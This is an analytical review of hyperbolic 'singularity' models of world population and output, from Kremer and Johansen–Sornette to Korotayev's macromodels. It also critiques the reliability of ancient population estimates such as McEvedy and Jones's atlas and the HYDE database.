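R² is the share of the variation in growth rates that the line accounts for. A slope of 0.524 means that the annual growth rate is about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. If growth followed that slope exactly from the 1960 population of 3.02 billion, population would reach infinity in 2023, within the 1960 paper's margin of error. The slope in the last row is about twice as large because the regression uses only the population at the start of each 200-year interval, and growth accelerates during the interval.

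The slope is far from zero in every row, and in three of the five rows the intercept is statistically indistinguishable from zero, as the model predicts. Three other historians' population series gave slopes of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.82, although the last series has only five intervals. Separate regressions for Europe, China and India also gave positive slopes, but they add less evidence than independent tests would, because those regions exchanged technology and their populations rose along with the world's.

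The high R² mostly reflects recent centuries. In Kremer's table, no growth rate before 1700 is above 0.25% a year, while the rate after 1960 is 2%, so a line that fits the modern points will have a high R² almost regardless of the earlier ones. The line's early errors are large relative to the growth rates themselves. For the thousand years after 4000 BCE, the table has 7 million people growing at 0.069% a year, almost twenty times the rate that a slope of 0.524 implies. Between 1000 BCE and 800 CE, the population more than quadrupled, from 50 million to 220 million, yet its growth rate fell from 0.14% to 0.09%.

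Kremer was aware of the weakness. In some of his tests, growth before 200 BCE was faster than the line allows, which he thought might be because people were settling new land or because of biological evolution. In regressions that give every interval equal weight, the relationship also loses statistical significance, by the usual test, after some disasters, including the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. He responded by looking at averages over very long periods. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BCE to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Growth had therefore accelerated well before the industrial revolution. But the growth rate only doubled between the last two periods, while the population at the start of the later period was more than forty times larger, so the averages are much stronger evidence that growth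 accelerated than that its rate was proportional to population.

A second difficulty is that something other than population could produce such a pattern. The calendar year has almost no explanatory power of its own, because it rises too steadily, but an exponential function of the year with a suitably chosen rate can displace population from the regression. Kremer answered that few obvious economic variables grew exponentially over such a long period. This makes population the more natural explanation but doesn't rule out the alternative.

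Kuznets would probably have been cautious about hyperbolic fits. According to *The Scientific Methods of Simon Kuznets* (Fogel, Fogel and colleagues, 2013), he distrusted simple curves with two or three constants when the observations were few and doubtful. A close fit could suggest an elegant law when several separate processes had produced the data. He taught this using Raymond Pearl's logistic curves for human populations, which had also fitted well.

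### Estimating the scale effect

The regressions in the table assume B = 1. Kremer also estimated B directly with nonlinear least squares, giving longer intervals more weight. He obtained 1.03 (standard error 0.081) from all 37 intervals and 1.22 (standard error 0.112), about two standard errors above 1, from the 35 that begin in 1960 or earlier. The estimate is close to 1 only if it includes the last two intervals, in which population growth was slowing and the model's mechanism had begun to fail. The estimate of 1.22 is therefore the better guide to the period the model describes.

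Giving every interval equal weight produced estimates of 0.907 and 1.43 for the exponent B. Kremer's table lists 1.43 for the full sample and 0.907 for the sample ending in 1960, but the labels appear to be reversed. With the constants printed beside it, an exponent of 1.43 gives growth of about 3.8% a year in the 1980s, when the actual rate was 1.8%, and no least-squares fit to the full sample would miss by so much. Swapping the labels would also mean that adding the latest data lowers B in both pairs of estimates.

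Kremer advised treating all four cautiously, since different exponents fit the data almost equally well. The choice of exponent matters for a forecast. At B = 0.907, each doubling of population takes 53% as long as the one before, compared with 37% at B = 1.43. Roodman also objects that the method treats random shocks inconsistently across intervals of different lengths, which led him to a different kind of model.

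### The flooded land bridges

World history provides only one data series, and anything else that rose over time will be correlated with population. Kremer therefore looked for societies that had developed separately. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut the land bridges that had connected the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. These regions had almost no technological contact until about 1500. If they began with similar technology and population densities, those with more land began with more people and should have advanced faster.

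By 1500, the technology of five regions separated by sea ranked in order of their land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians and Tasmanians both lived by hunting and gathering, but Tasmanians lacked mainland tools such as the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If all orders were equally likely, the chance of this one would be 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island.

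The model also gives numbers. When B = 1, the reciprocal of population falls at the constant rate s. If every region starts at the same density d₀, then after t years a region with land area T has a density d that satisfies

1/d = 1/d₀ − s·T·t

The reciprocal of density falls at a rate proportional to a region's area, so a small difference in density can become very large as a large region approaches its singularity. Kremer set the initial density, d₀, to 0.031 people per square kilometre, the estimated world average in 10,000 BCE, and chose the constant s to match the Old World's density in 1500.

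| Region | Land (million km²) | Population c. 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Model's density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – |

The area for Flinders Island comes from Kremer's text; his own table has ten times as much.

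The model's match to the data is weaker than it looks, although Kremer found it surprisingly good for so crude a model. He chose s to reproduce the Old World's density. The model predicts almost no change in Australia and Tasmania, but one would expect the same if hunter-gatherers simply remained hunter-gatherers. The Americas are the only demanding test, and there the model's density is less than a sixth of the estimate. Kremer's population figure for the Americas is at the low end of the published range, and a higher figure would widen the gap.

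The value of s, 0.0335 per billion people, is also implausible. It means that each billion people adds 3.35 percentage points to annual growth, more than six times the slope in the world regressions. At that value, the Old World's 407 million people would have been growing at 1.4% a year in 1500 and reached a singularity about 73 years later. In Kremer's own data, world population grew by about 0.25% a year during the 16th century. Kremer suggested that the starting population may have been larger than assumed and that sub-Saharan Africa should perhaps be treated separately. With both changes, the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2 people per square kilometre, still little more than half the estimated density.

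This leaves the ranking, which has only five cases. The order had a 1 in 120 chance of arising at random, but that doesn't rule out other explanations that would produce the same order, such as geography. A larger landmass usually has more kinds of climate and more wild species that people can farm or herd. The Old World had wheat, rice, cattle and horses, while Australia had very few species suitable for crops or livestock. A larger land area could therefore have led to more advanced technology even if the number of inventors made no difference. Kremer himself used geography to explain why Tasmania was about as densely populated as Australia, pointing out that more than half of Australia is inhospitable desert.

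Disease complicates comparing densities. In the Malthusian equation, a deadlier environment raises m, the income at which births balance deaths, and so lowers the population that a given technology supports. With λ = 1/3, raising m by 10% cuts the population by a quarter. Regions with the same technology could therefore have had quite different densities. Epidemics after 1492 also make the earlier population of the Americas hard to estimate.

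Tasmania is the most persuasive of Kremer's regional cases because it held many of these things nearly constant. Its people had once been connected to the mainland and shared its tools, but archaeological finds indicate that they later lost the ability to make bone tools. A few thousand people may be too few to preserve every skill, let alone add new ones. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* observes that many foraging societies elsewhere also kept stone-age techniques until they met the modern world. But losing skills in a group of a few thousand differs from inventing faster in a population of billions. Kremer thought such losses mattered little to the world as a whole, so Tasmania provides little evidence about the size of B.

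### Why income does not stay at subsistence

The derivation assumes that income per person stays at m, but nothing in the theory implies that it will once growth is fast. Population is by definition constant when income equals m, so income must be somewhat higher for births to exceed deaths and population to grow. At ancient growth rates the difference was tiny, so treating income as constant caused little error.

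In the fuller version of his model, Kremer let population adjust at a limited speed. Each increase in population speeds up invention, so population must then grow faster to absorb the gains. Faster population growth requires higher income, so income rises gradually along with population. Eventually the required growth rate exceeds the fastest rate at which people have children who survive. With a slope of 0.524 percentage points per billion people, the required rate would be 2.1% a year at 4 billion people and 4.2% at 8 billion, which is close to the biological limit. Beyond that limit, population can't keep up with output, so incomes must rise.

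Kremer also assumed that population growth rises with income when incomes are low and falls as income rises when they are high. He based this on economic theory and on surveys of earlier studies, which found that population growth rose with income over most of history and that fertility fell at the higher incomes of recent times. With this assumption, the model itself produces a demographic transition. He noted that without one, population in the simple equation would become infinite at a finite date. He expected population growth to slow because of prosperity and falling fertility, not famine or environmental collapse.

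In *Population, Technology, and Growth*, Oded Galor and David Weil describe the same transition in three stages, with an intermediate regime between the Malthusian one and modern growth. In the intermediate regime, population growth absorbs much of the growth in output, but income per person rises slowly. Later the link between income and population growth reverses.

After the reversal, even Kremer's most favourable invention equation has no singularity. A singularity requires better technology to keep increasing the number of inventors, and in this theory that happens only while people respond to higher incomes by having larger surviving families. With φ = 1 and ψ = 1, technology grows at the rate g·N, where N is population. If population levels off, that rate becomes constant and technology grows exponentially. If population keeps growing at a steady percentage, technology's growth keeps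 accelerating, but technology remains finite at every date. With φ below 1, the long-run growth rate of technology is proportional to the growth rate of population, so it falls to zero if population stops growing.

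## How were the fits extended from population to world output?

Output follows the same hyperbola as population only while income per person stays constant. Incomes have risen since about 1800, so output needs its own curve. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette looked for a single date at which population, output and share prices would all become infinite. A Russian group around the anthropologist Andrey Korotayev instead derived separate curves for population and output from one pair of equations.

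### One date for population, output and share prices

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) used United Nations population figures from the year 0 to 1998 and the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output for the same period. They also used six stock market indices. The Dow Jones average, reconstructed back to 1790, is the longest, and the others begin between 1871 and 1938.

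On a logarithmic scale every series curves upward, so growth was faster than exponential. The date is harder to find, because many combinations of date and exponent fitted almost equally well when Johansen and Sornette let both vary. They therefore used log-log plots with dates chosen in advance, which gave the population slopes that Yakovenko cites. For output they tried 2040, 2050 and 2060, and a straight line fitted reasonably well for each. The output data are therefore compatible with a date in that range, but Johansen and Sornette never estimated one from them.

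Their output curve is also not the hyperbola of the earlier sections. To reduce the effect of inflation, they applied the power law to the logarithm of output, G:

log G = C·(t_c − t)^z, with z below zero

Output is then the exponential of a hyperbola, which rises far more steeply near t_c than a hyperbola does. The exponent z also depends on the unit of measurement. Restating output in billions of dollars subtracts nine from its base-ten logarithm and changes the slope of the plot. The exponent for a stock index likewise depends on the index's starting level, which is arbitrary. Little can therefore be concluded from the fact that all six indices had exponents near −1 (they range from −0.68 to −1.40), which Johansen and Sornette thought remarkable.

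### Oscillations around the curve

The headline date of 2052 ± 10 comes from a more elaborate fit to population. A plain power law gave 2078, with an exponent of −1.9, or a scale effect B of about 0.53. The estimates swing above and below that curve, and Johansen and Sornette modelled the swings with a cosine:

p(t) = A₁ + (t_c − t)^β·[B₁ + C₁·cos(ω·log(t_c − t) + φ)]

The cosine repeats at equal steps in the logarithm of the time remaining, so each swing is shorter than the last by a constant factor, about 2.7 in the best fit. If one swing lasts 270 years, the next lasts 100 and the one after that lasts 37. Physicists have found such "log-periodic" oscillations in materials close to breaking, and the two authors had already used them to study stock market crashes. Adding the cosine cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size and moved the date to 2056.

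Some improvement was inevitable, because the formula has seven constants and the population series had 18 points. Johansen and Sornette argued that A₁, B₁ and C₁ should not count as free, since the computer can solve for them once it has the other four. But those three are still fitted to the data, so they also make a close fit easier to obtain.

They also repeated the fit on shorter and longer versions of the series.

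| Last year of data | Number of points | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 15 | 2034 |
| 1980 | 16 | 2043 |
| 1990 | 17 | 2043 |
| 1998 | 18 | 2056 |
| 1999 | 19 | 2062 |

Dropping up to three of the oldest points instead left the date between 2053 and 2059. The ten-year margin is the spread across seven of these eight overlapping versions, excluding the one that ends in 1970, so it is not a standard error. The dates in the table also clearly trend later, moving by 28 years as the data lengthened by 30, which is what one would expect if growth was already falling behind the curve.

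For the Dow Jones average they used a formula with nine constants. Its three best fits put the singularity in 2053, 2046 and 2067, with typical errors that differ by less than 0.3%. They preferred 2053, which had the smallest error and the most plausible constants. That fit predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it was still far below 100,000 in 2026. The dates from population and share prices agree, but both fits are very flexible, and either could easily have given a date ten or twenty years earlier or later.

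### How two variables can explode together

Johansen and Sornette had a theoretical reason to expect a shared date. They took a standard growth model in which technology, A, and capital, K (machines, buildings and so on), each help the other to grow. With a fixed population, and with φ again standing for the effect of existing technology on the search for more, the equations are

dA/dt = b·A^φ·K^η

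dK/dt = a·A^(1−α)·K^α

Here η measures how much capital helps research, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much capital adds to production. If capital were constant, technology would reach a singularity only with φ above 1. Capital would never reach a singularity if technology were constant.

To see what happens when both grow, suppose that A is proportional to (t_c − t)^(−δ) and K to (t_c − t)^(−κ). Substituting these into the equations and matching the powers of (t_c − t) on each side gives

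δ = (1 + η − α) / [(1 − α)(φ + η − 1)]

κ = (2 − φ − α) / [(1 − α)(φ + η − 1)]

For φ below 1, both exponents are positive whenever φ + η is greater than 1. With φ = 0.6 and η = 0.6, for instance, neither technology nor capital could explode alone, but together they do, at the same date. Several economic series could therefore share a singularity. However, Johansen and Sornette did not measure the exponents, so whether the real economy meets the condition remains an open question.

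### A singularity as a change of regime

Both physicists regarded a singularity as an idealisation that "foreshadows" a change of regime, and neither expected anything to become infinite. They compared it to a coin spinning on a table, which rattles faster and faster as it settles, towards an infinite rate, until friction stops it. They argued that the planet's limits would similarly round off the population curve before t_c. They dated the peak of population growth to 1970, some 80 years before their singularity. Since 80 years is only about 4% of a 2,000-year record, they concluded that the transition had already begun. Their scenarios for what comes next included a severe recession as ecosystems fail, a society that values knowledge above material goods, and the settlement of other planets, which might start a new round of accelerating growth.

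This interpretation makes the date hard to test, because either faster or slower growth in the decades before 2052 would be compatible with it. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, instead places the change in 1960–1970, when the growth rates of population and of surplus output per person peaked together, at about 3 billion people. He suggests that the change was abrupt, like a liquid freezing, and that the later dates come from extending an idealised curve past the point where it applied.

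### The compact macromodels

Korotayev worked with Artemy Malkov, of the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, and Daria Khaltourina. Their "compact macromodels" describe the whole world with two or three equations. The version in Korotayev (2005), in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, covers population N and technology K:

dN/dt = a(bK − N)N

dK/dt = cNK

The quantity bK is the number of people the Earth can support. The population, N, moves towards that limit, and a larger population raises the limit faster. If N adjusts quickly, it stays close to bK and follows Kremer's hyperbola.

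The model gave an R² of .998 for 1650–1962, .997 for 500 BCE–1962 and .964 for 10,000–500 BCE. But c had to be about eight times as large for the earliest period as for the period after 500 BCE. Korotayev inferred that the "world system", the network of societies that exchanged innovations, changed radically in the first millennium BCE. The fall in c is hard to reconcile with closer contact between societies, which should let each invention reach more people and so raise c.

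Many social scientists reject the idea that humanity formed a single system so early, since nobody in Tasmania had contact with China. Korotayev replies in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development* that iron-working spread from the Atlantic to the Pacific within a few centuries. He estimated in a 2005 paper that over 90% of the world's people lived in the connected regions by the first century CE. Part of his case is circular, because he also counts the hyperbolic trend as evidence of the system. The archaeological part is sound, but it creates another difficulty, raised by the anthropologist Graber (2008) in *Review of Andrey Korotayev, Artemy Malkov, and Daria Khaltourina*. The equations assume direct and continuous interaction, whereas innovations often took centuries to pass from one region to the next.

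### Deriving the curve for output

Nobody has figures for the level of technology over two thousand years. In *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, Korotayev and Malkov therefore replaced it with surplus output per person, S. This is income per person minus Kremer's subsistence level m, which they set at $440 in 1990 dollars. The core model is

dN/dt = aSN

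dS/dt = bNS

In the first equation, the growth rate of population is proportional to the surplus, S, because better-fed people have a lower death rate. The second equation takes more steps to derive. If technology improves at a steady rate, population growth absorbs most of the gain, and the surplus settles at a level proportional to that rate. In Kremer's theory the rate is itself proportional to population, N, so S is proportional to N. The yearly increase in S is then proportional to the yearly increase in N, which is aSN by the first equation.

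Dividing one equation by the other gives dN/dS = a/b, so N equals (a/b)·S plus a constant. When the constant is zero, S = (b/a)·N, and substituting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = bN². The solutions are

N = 1 / [b(t_c − t)]

S = 1 / [a(t_c − t)]

Total output is subsistence output plus surplus output:

G = mN + SN = m / [b(t_c − t)] + 1 / [ab(t_c − t)²]

Far from t_c, the first term is larger and output follows population, with a scale effect B of 1. Close to t_c, the second term is larger and B is 0.5. Output then rises as 1/(t_c − t)², which Korotayev and Malkov call a quadratic hyperbola. Golosovsky estimates that the surplus did not match subsistence income until about 1870, so the first term was larger for most of history.

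*Analytical properties of a three-compartmental dynamical demographic model* (Postnikov, 2015) shows that the hyperbola is exact only if the constant is zero, which means population and surplus have to start in the right proportion. Korotayev and Malkov's simulation starts in the year 1 with 231 million people and a surplus of $4.23, whereas an exact hyperbola would need a surplus of about $222. Their simulated population therefore begins almost flat and approaches a hyperbola much later. Their printed value of *a* also appears to be a misprint. With the other constants they give, it puts the singularity at about 1600, while a value about a fifth lower comes close to the real figures for 1973.

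### The economic doomsday of 2005

Korotayev and Malkov fitted both shapes of curve to Maddison's estimates of population and output for the years 1 to 1973.

| Series | Curve | Singularity date | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1/(t_c − t) | 2014 | .9991 |
| Population | 1/(t_c − t)² | 2065 | .9963 |
| Output | 1/(t_c − t) | 1987 | .9956 |
| Output | 1/(t_c − t)² | 2006 | .9986 |

The best-fitting date for output was 2005.56 before rounding, and they imitated von Foerster by naming Saturday 23 July 2005 as an "economic doomsday". Maddison published his figures only in 2001, and they offered the date as one that von Foerster could have found with such data, not as a forecast.

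World output fell below this curve as soon as the data ended. The curve's growth rate is 2/(t_c − t), which is 6% a year in 1973 and 26% in 1998, but actual growth between those years averaged about 3%. For 1998 the curve gives $304 trillion in 1990 dollars, nine times Maddison's estimate of $34 trillion. In 2005, when the curve becomes infinite, actual output was about $45 trillion and grew by 4% to 5%.

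In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) call the date's closeness to the 2008 financial crisis a coincidence. They are right, but they say the fit was of output per person when it was of total output. Their own fit, with data up to 2018, puts the singularity for output in 2048. That date is unreliable because the total they use for 2018 is 3.4 million billion dollars, about thirty times actual world output. Dividing 3.4 million by their 169 countries gives about 20,000, a plausible average income per person in dollars, so they may have added up incomes per person instead of national outputs.

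### How little a high R² shows

All four fits in the table have an R² above .995, but their singularity dates differ by up to 78 years. Korotayev and Malkov preferred the first and last fits because they have the higher R² and are the ones their theory predicts. But the theory also requires population and output to have the same singularity date, and the dates from those two fits are eight years apart.

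Comparing the preferred output curve with Maddison's estimates, in billions of 1990 dollars, shows how much an R² of .9986 can hide.

| Year | Maddison's estimate | Fitted curve | Curve as share of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 4.3 | 4% |
| 1500 | 247 | 68 | 27% |
| 1820 | 694 | 504 | 73% |
| 1870 | 1,101 | 944 | 86% |
| 1913 | 2,705 | 2,026 | 75% |
| 1950 | 5,336 | 5,622 | 105% |
| 1973 | 16,059 | 16,371 | 102% |

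The curve's figure for world output in the year 1 is too low by a factor of 24. This barely lowers R², which is calculated from squared gaps in dollars, because the gap of $98 billion is tiny beside the $16 trillion of 1973. The simulation of the core model starts from the correct figure for the year 1 and has the same R² of .9986, so R² is not a useful test of how well a curve describes the ancient economy.

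Graber raises a second problem, autocorrelation, meaning that each value in a series resembles its neighbours. Population in 1900 was close to population in 1890, so the two figures are not independent evidence. Regressions that treat them as independent exaggerate both R² and statistical significance. This happens whenever one steadily rising quantity is regressed on another. The usual symptom is a long run of points on the same side of the line, as in the table above, where the estimates lie above the curve at every date up to 1913. Graber also complains that the authors never systematically compared the hyperbola with serious alternatives.

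Golosovsky supplies one such competitor. He replaces the population equation with

dN/dt = rNS/(S + m)

and keeps the equation for surplus. The growth rate of population can now never exceed r, however large the surplus becomes. Population stays finite at every date, and so does the surplus, although its growth rate keeps rising. With no extra constants, this version describes the relation between population and surplus up to about 1960, while the core model should hold, in Golosovsky's view, only until about 1870. It has a fault of its own, since his fitted r is 1.3% a year and actual population growth reached 2.1%. Still, an equation without any singularity can follow the same record for most of its length.

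### Tests of the mechanism

Korotayev and Malkov's best answer to such criticism is that they tested the relationships within the model as well as the curve. From the year 1 to 1973, the population growth rate rose with the surplus (correlation .96). For the less obvious prediction that surplus is proportional to population, they found an R² of .98 for the years 1 to 2002. The yearly increases in population and surplus also rose together, at about a million people for each extra dollar of surplus (R² = .92).

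Most of these tests share the weakness that Graber describes, since population, surplus and their growth all rise over time. They also use very few intervals, only eight or nine in the two tests that use growth. The model also requires the lines to pass through the origin, and whether they do depends on the choice of m, the subsistence level. Maddison estimated income per person in the year 1 at $444, so a subsistence level of $440 leaves a surplus of $4. Maddison put subsistence at $400, which would make the surplus $44.

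One of their tests avoids shared trends by comparing countries in a single year. In 1960, among countries with incomes between $440 and $3,500 per person, death rates were lower where incomes were higher, with a correlation of −.63. This supports the link from income to population growth, although the data come from an age of vaccines and antibiotics. Their evidence for the link from population to invention is entirely indirect, because the model contains no measure of technology.

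### Literacy and the end of the hyperbola

To describe the slowdown after the 1960s, Korotayev, Malkov and Khaltourina added a third variable, the literate share of the population, L:

dN/dt = aSN(1 − L)

dS/dt = bNS

dL/dt = cSL(1 − L)

The factor (1 − L) determines how much the surplus increases population. The model behaves like the core model when almost nobody can read, but once almost everyone can, a larger surplus no longer raises population, because educated women have fewer children. Literacy follows an S-shaped path and rises faster when the surplus is larger.

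Postnikov solved these equations without a computer simulation. Dividing the third by the first gives dL/dN = (c/a)·L/N, so literacy is a power of population:

L = L₀·(N/N₀)^(c/a)

Population growth stops when L reaches 1, at a population of N₀·L₀^(−a/c). In the simulations a/c was 1.32, so population has reached 40% of its final size when half of all people can read. This limit on population also removes the singularity in output. The growth rate of the surplus is bN, so once N levels off, the surplus grows exponentially.

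Golosovsky points out that the model reproduces the slowdown in population growth but not the one in economic growth. In the equations, the surplus grows fastest once population has reached its maximum, but the surplus's actual growth rate peaked at about 4% a year in the 1960s and then fell. The equations also cannot produce a shrinking population, because (1 − L) never falls below zero, even though many countries with almost universal literacy now have more deaths than births.

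### Milestones of cosmic and biological history

Korotayev (2017) later fitted a hyperbola to a far longer record in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*. The futurists Theodore Modis and Ray Kurzweil had compiled 27 milestones, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet, and the physicist Alexander Panov had listed 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. The rate of change is 1 divided by the number of years between neighbouring milestones. For the Modis–Kurzweil list, Korotayev found that this rate is close to 2.05/(2029 − t), with an R² of .9989. The same method gives a singularity date of 2027 for Panov's list.

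Kurzweil expects technology to speed up enormously around such a date. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, instead treats it as an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slow.

The pattern may reflect how people choose milestones more than it reflects history. A rate of 2.05/(2029 − t) means each gap between milestones is about half the time left until 2029. Anyone who remembers recent events in more detail will tend to choose milestones spaced this way, perhaps 10,000, 5,000 and 2,500 years ago, which puts the singularity close to the time of writing.

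Bellina and colleagues refitted both lists and got 2058 ± 18 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 2016 ± 3 for Panov's. The 2016 date had passed before they published, which they attribute to the point where the data end. They also object that milestones arrive one at a time. A version of their model that moves in steps has no singularity, as in Ord's argument about feedback that takes time. This version puts the next two Modis–Kurzweil milestones in about 2045 and 2065, the second after the supposed singularity in 2058.

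Their final objection is to treating milestones and population as one process. They assume that any combination of existing milestones can lead to a new one. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of milestones, M, so

dM/dt = ν·e^(βM)

If ρ is the rate dM/dt, differentiating gives dρ/dt = βρ², so the rate grows hyperbolically. The number of milestones then rises only as the logarithm of 1/(t_c − t), whereas in the population fits the number of people is itself hyperbolic. The two kinds of record follow different equations, even though the fitted dates of 2027 and 2029 are close to von Foerster's.

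## How reliable are the figures for ancient population and output?

Every fit so far relies on population estimates for the time before modern censuses, which began in the late 18th century and became common only in the 19th. Researchers take these estimates from a handful of reconstructions, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, and they base estimates of ancient output on the same population figures.

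### How an ancient population figure is made

Researchers estimate prehistoric populations by multiplying the inhabited area by an assumed population density. In *Scientific American* in September 1960, the ecologist Edward Deevey multiplied 85 million square kilometres by 0.012 people per square kilometre to get about one million people in 300,000 BCE. He also estimated 125,000 people for 1,000,000 BCE and 3.34 million for 25,000 BCE. Kremer and Roodman both used these estimates, and Roodman thought nobody had clearly improved on them. The extra digits in a figure like 3.34 million mean little, because any error in the assumed density causes a proportional error in the total.

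Roodman also found a mistake in a later estimate of this type. In 1984 Kenneth Weiss published a population figure of 0.5 million for the period between 1,000,000 and 500,000 BCE, but the area and density in his paper multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss assumed that the paper contained an error.

A few counts survive from the last two thousand years. A Chinese census of the year 2 recorded nearly 60 million people. Roman censuses are harder to interpret, because historians disagree about whether the roughly 4 million citizens Augustus counted in 28 BCE include women and children. According to Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), serious estimates of the empire's population based on the census figures differ by a factor of three. Estimates also vary widely for Australia, which has no early count. A contributor to the blog Statistical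 Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science notes that modern estimates for 1788 run from 300,000 to 1.5 million. Kremer's regional comparison used 200,000 for Australia in 1500.

Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases, and Richard Jones filled the remaining gaps with their *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which covers the whole world, in many places back to 400 BCE or earlier. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane shows in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), a working paper that the *Journal of Economic History* published in 2023, that McEvedy and Jones often worked backward from the earliest census. Doing this properly requires records of births, deaths and migration, which seldom exist, so they tended to choose a round growth rate instead. In the atlas, the population doubles between the years 1 and 1000 in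 35% of the countries with figures for both dates.

They also borrowed figures from neighbouring countries. They give Afghanistan half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda identical populations until 1800. Their figures for Burma start in 400 BCE, but the evidence they cite is a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871. For medieval Poland they relied on general ideas about likely population densities. They were candid about this, writing in their introduction that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often."

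England is one of the few places where later research allows a check on McEvedy and Jones's population atlas. The atlas shows the population of England and Wales growing by 0.32% a year from 1600 to 1650 and by 0.26% from 1650 to 1700. E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield, who worked back from the 1841 census using estimates of births, deaths and migration, found growth of 0.5% a year in the first period and a slight decline in the second. If the atlas missed half a century of stagnation in a country with unusually good records, it could easily have missed longer episodes elsewhere.

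### Why the sources agree

Roodman found that world totals from different authors rarely differ by more than 30%, because authors have copied, adjusted and extended one another's figures. Bradford De Long, whose output figures Johansen and Sornette used, made the same comparison in 1998 and warned that agreement between estimates does not show that they are correct. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that their totals match earlier ones largely because of their method.

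They also let their expectations about how population grew influence their estimates. Their total for the year 1 is about 170 million, roughly 100 million below their total for the year 1000. They defended the low figure by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone accepted. The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben objected in 1979 that most authors avoided the uncertainties of ancient history by assuming more or less regular exponential growth. He estimated about 250 million people in both the year 1 and the year 1000.

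Most later series derive from the atlas. Kremer took his figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from it. Maddison used it to fill gaps in his data after 1500 and relied on it extensively for earlier dates. He changed only 23% of its country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500.

Yakovenko took his figures for the years before 1800 from HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, a Dutch database for climate modellers. According to *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017), HYDE's population figures before 1950 come largely from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci. Roodman suspects that Livi-Bacci copied Biraben. The fits by Kremer, Korotayev, Roodman and Yakovenko are therefore not four independent pieces of evidence about the ancient world.

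The HYDE database supplies population figures at evenly spaced dates by interpolating between older estimates. Roodman avoided it because interpolated points can be mistaken for additional evidence. A smooth early curve in HYDE may reflect only the interpolation method.

Recent revisions have not solved the problem. Version 3.5 of HYDE appeared in June 2025 as Klein Goldewijk's *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget* (2025). Its additions, according to the Copernicus Land Change Lab's *HYDE project* page, include radiocarbon evidence for the start of farming in Eurasia and revised populations for Africa between 1850 and 1950. The radiocarbon evidence may improve the dating of early farming, but it is not a count of people.

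### How far Guinnane's critique reaches

Guinnane mainly criticizes research that compares countries. McEvedy and Jones often gave one figure for a whole region, and some economists divided it among modern states. About three-quarters of the African countries in the studies he examined are such "clones". They necessarily grow at the same rate as their region, so counting them separately adds no information.

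One of the studies, by Ashraf and Galor, tests the Malthusian link between technology and population. When Guinnane removed the clones, the main relationship was still statistically significant, but its size changed greatly. A deeper problem is that McEvedy and Jones sometimes inferred a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. If they assigned more people to places with more advanced farming, a correlation between technology and population partly reflects their own assumption.

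He also replicated Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian's estimate of how much the potato raised population in the Old World. Without the African clones, the estimate falls only from 0.033 to 0.030, but it is no longer statistically significant. Without any clones, it rises to 0.058 and is significant again, while removing Africa altogether cuts it to 0.021. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the replication does not show that there is no effect.

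No formal reply to Guinnane seems to have appeared, but the economists had defended McEvedy and Jones's atlas earlier. Ashraf and Galor called it unparalleled as a source of comparable figures. Nunn and Qian argued that random errors in the quantity being explained make an estimate less precise but don't bias it. Guinnane answers that the errors are not random in the required sense, because McEvedy and Jones rounded large populations more coarsely than small ones. His claim is closer to the one in his title, that nobody knows the right numbers, than to the Long Now Foundation's summary that the data are wrong.

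World totals are less affected by some of these problems because they don't have to be divided among modern states. Independent errors in different countries also partly cancel in the total, but errors from a shared assumption do not. If McEvedy and Jones expected smooth growth everywhere, the sum of their country estimates would grow smoothly even if the actual population did not.

### From population to output

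Estimating ancient output requires figures for income per person as well as population, and there is even less evidence for income. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, identifies only two serious attempts at a long-run series for the world economy, De Long's and the project that continues Maddison's work.

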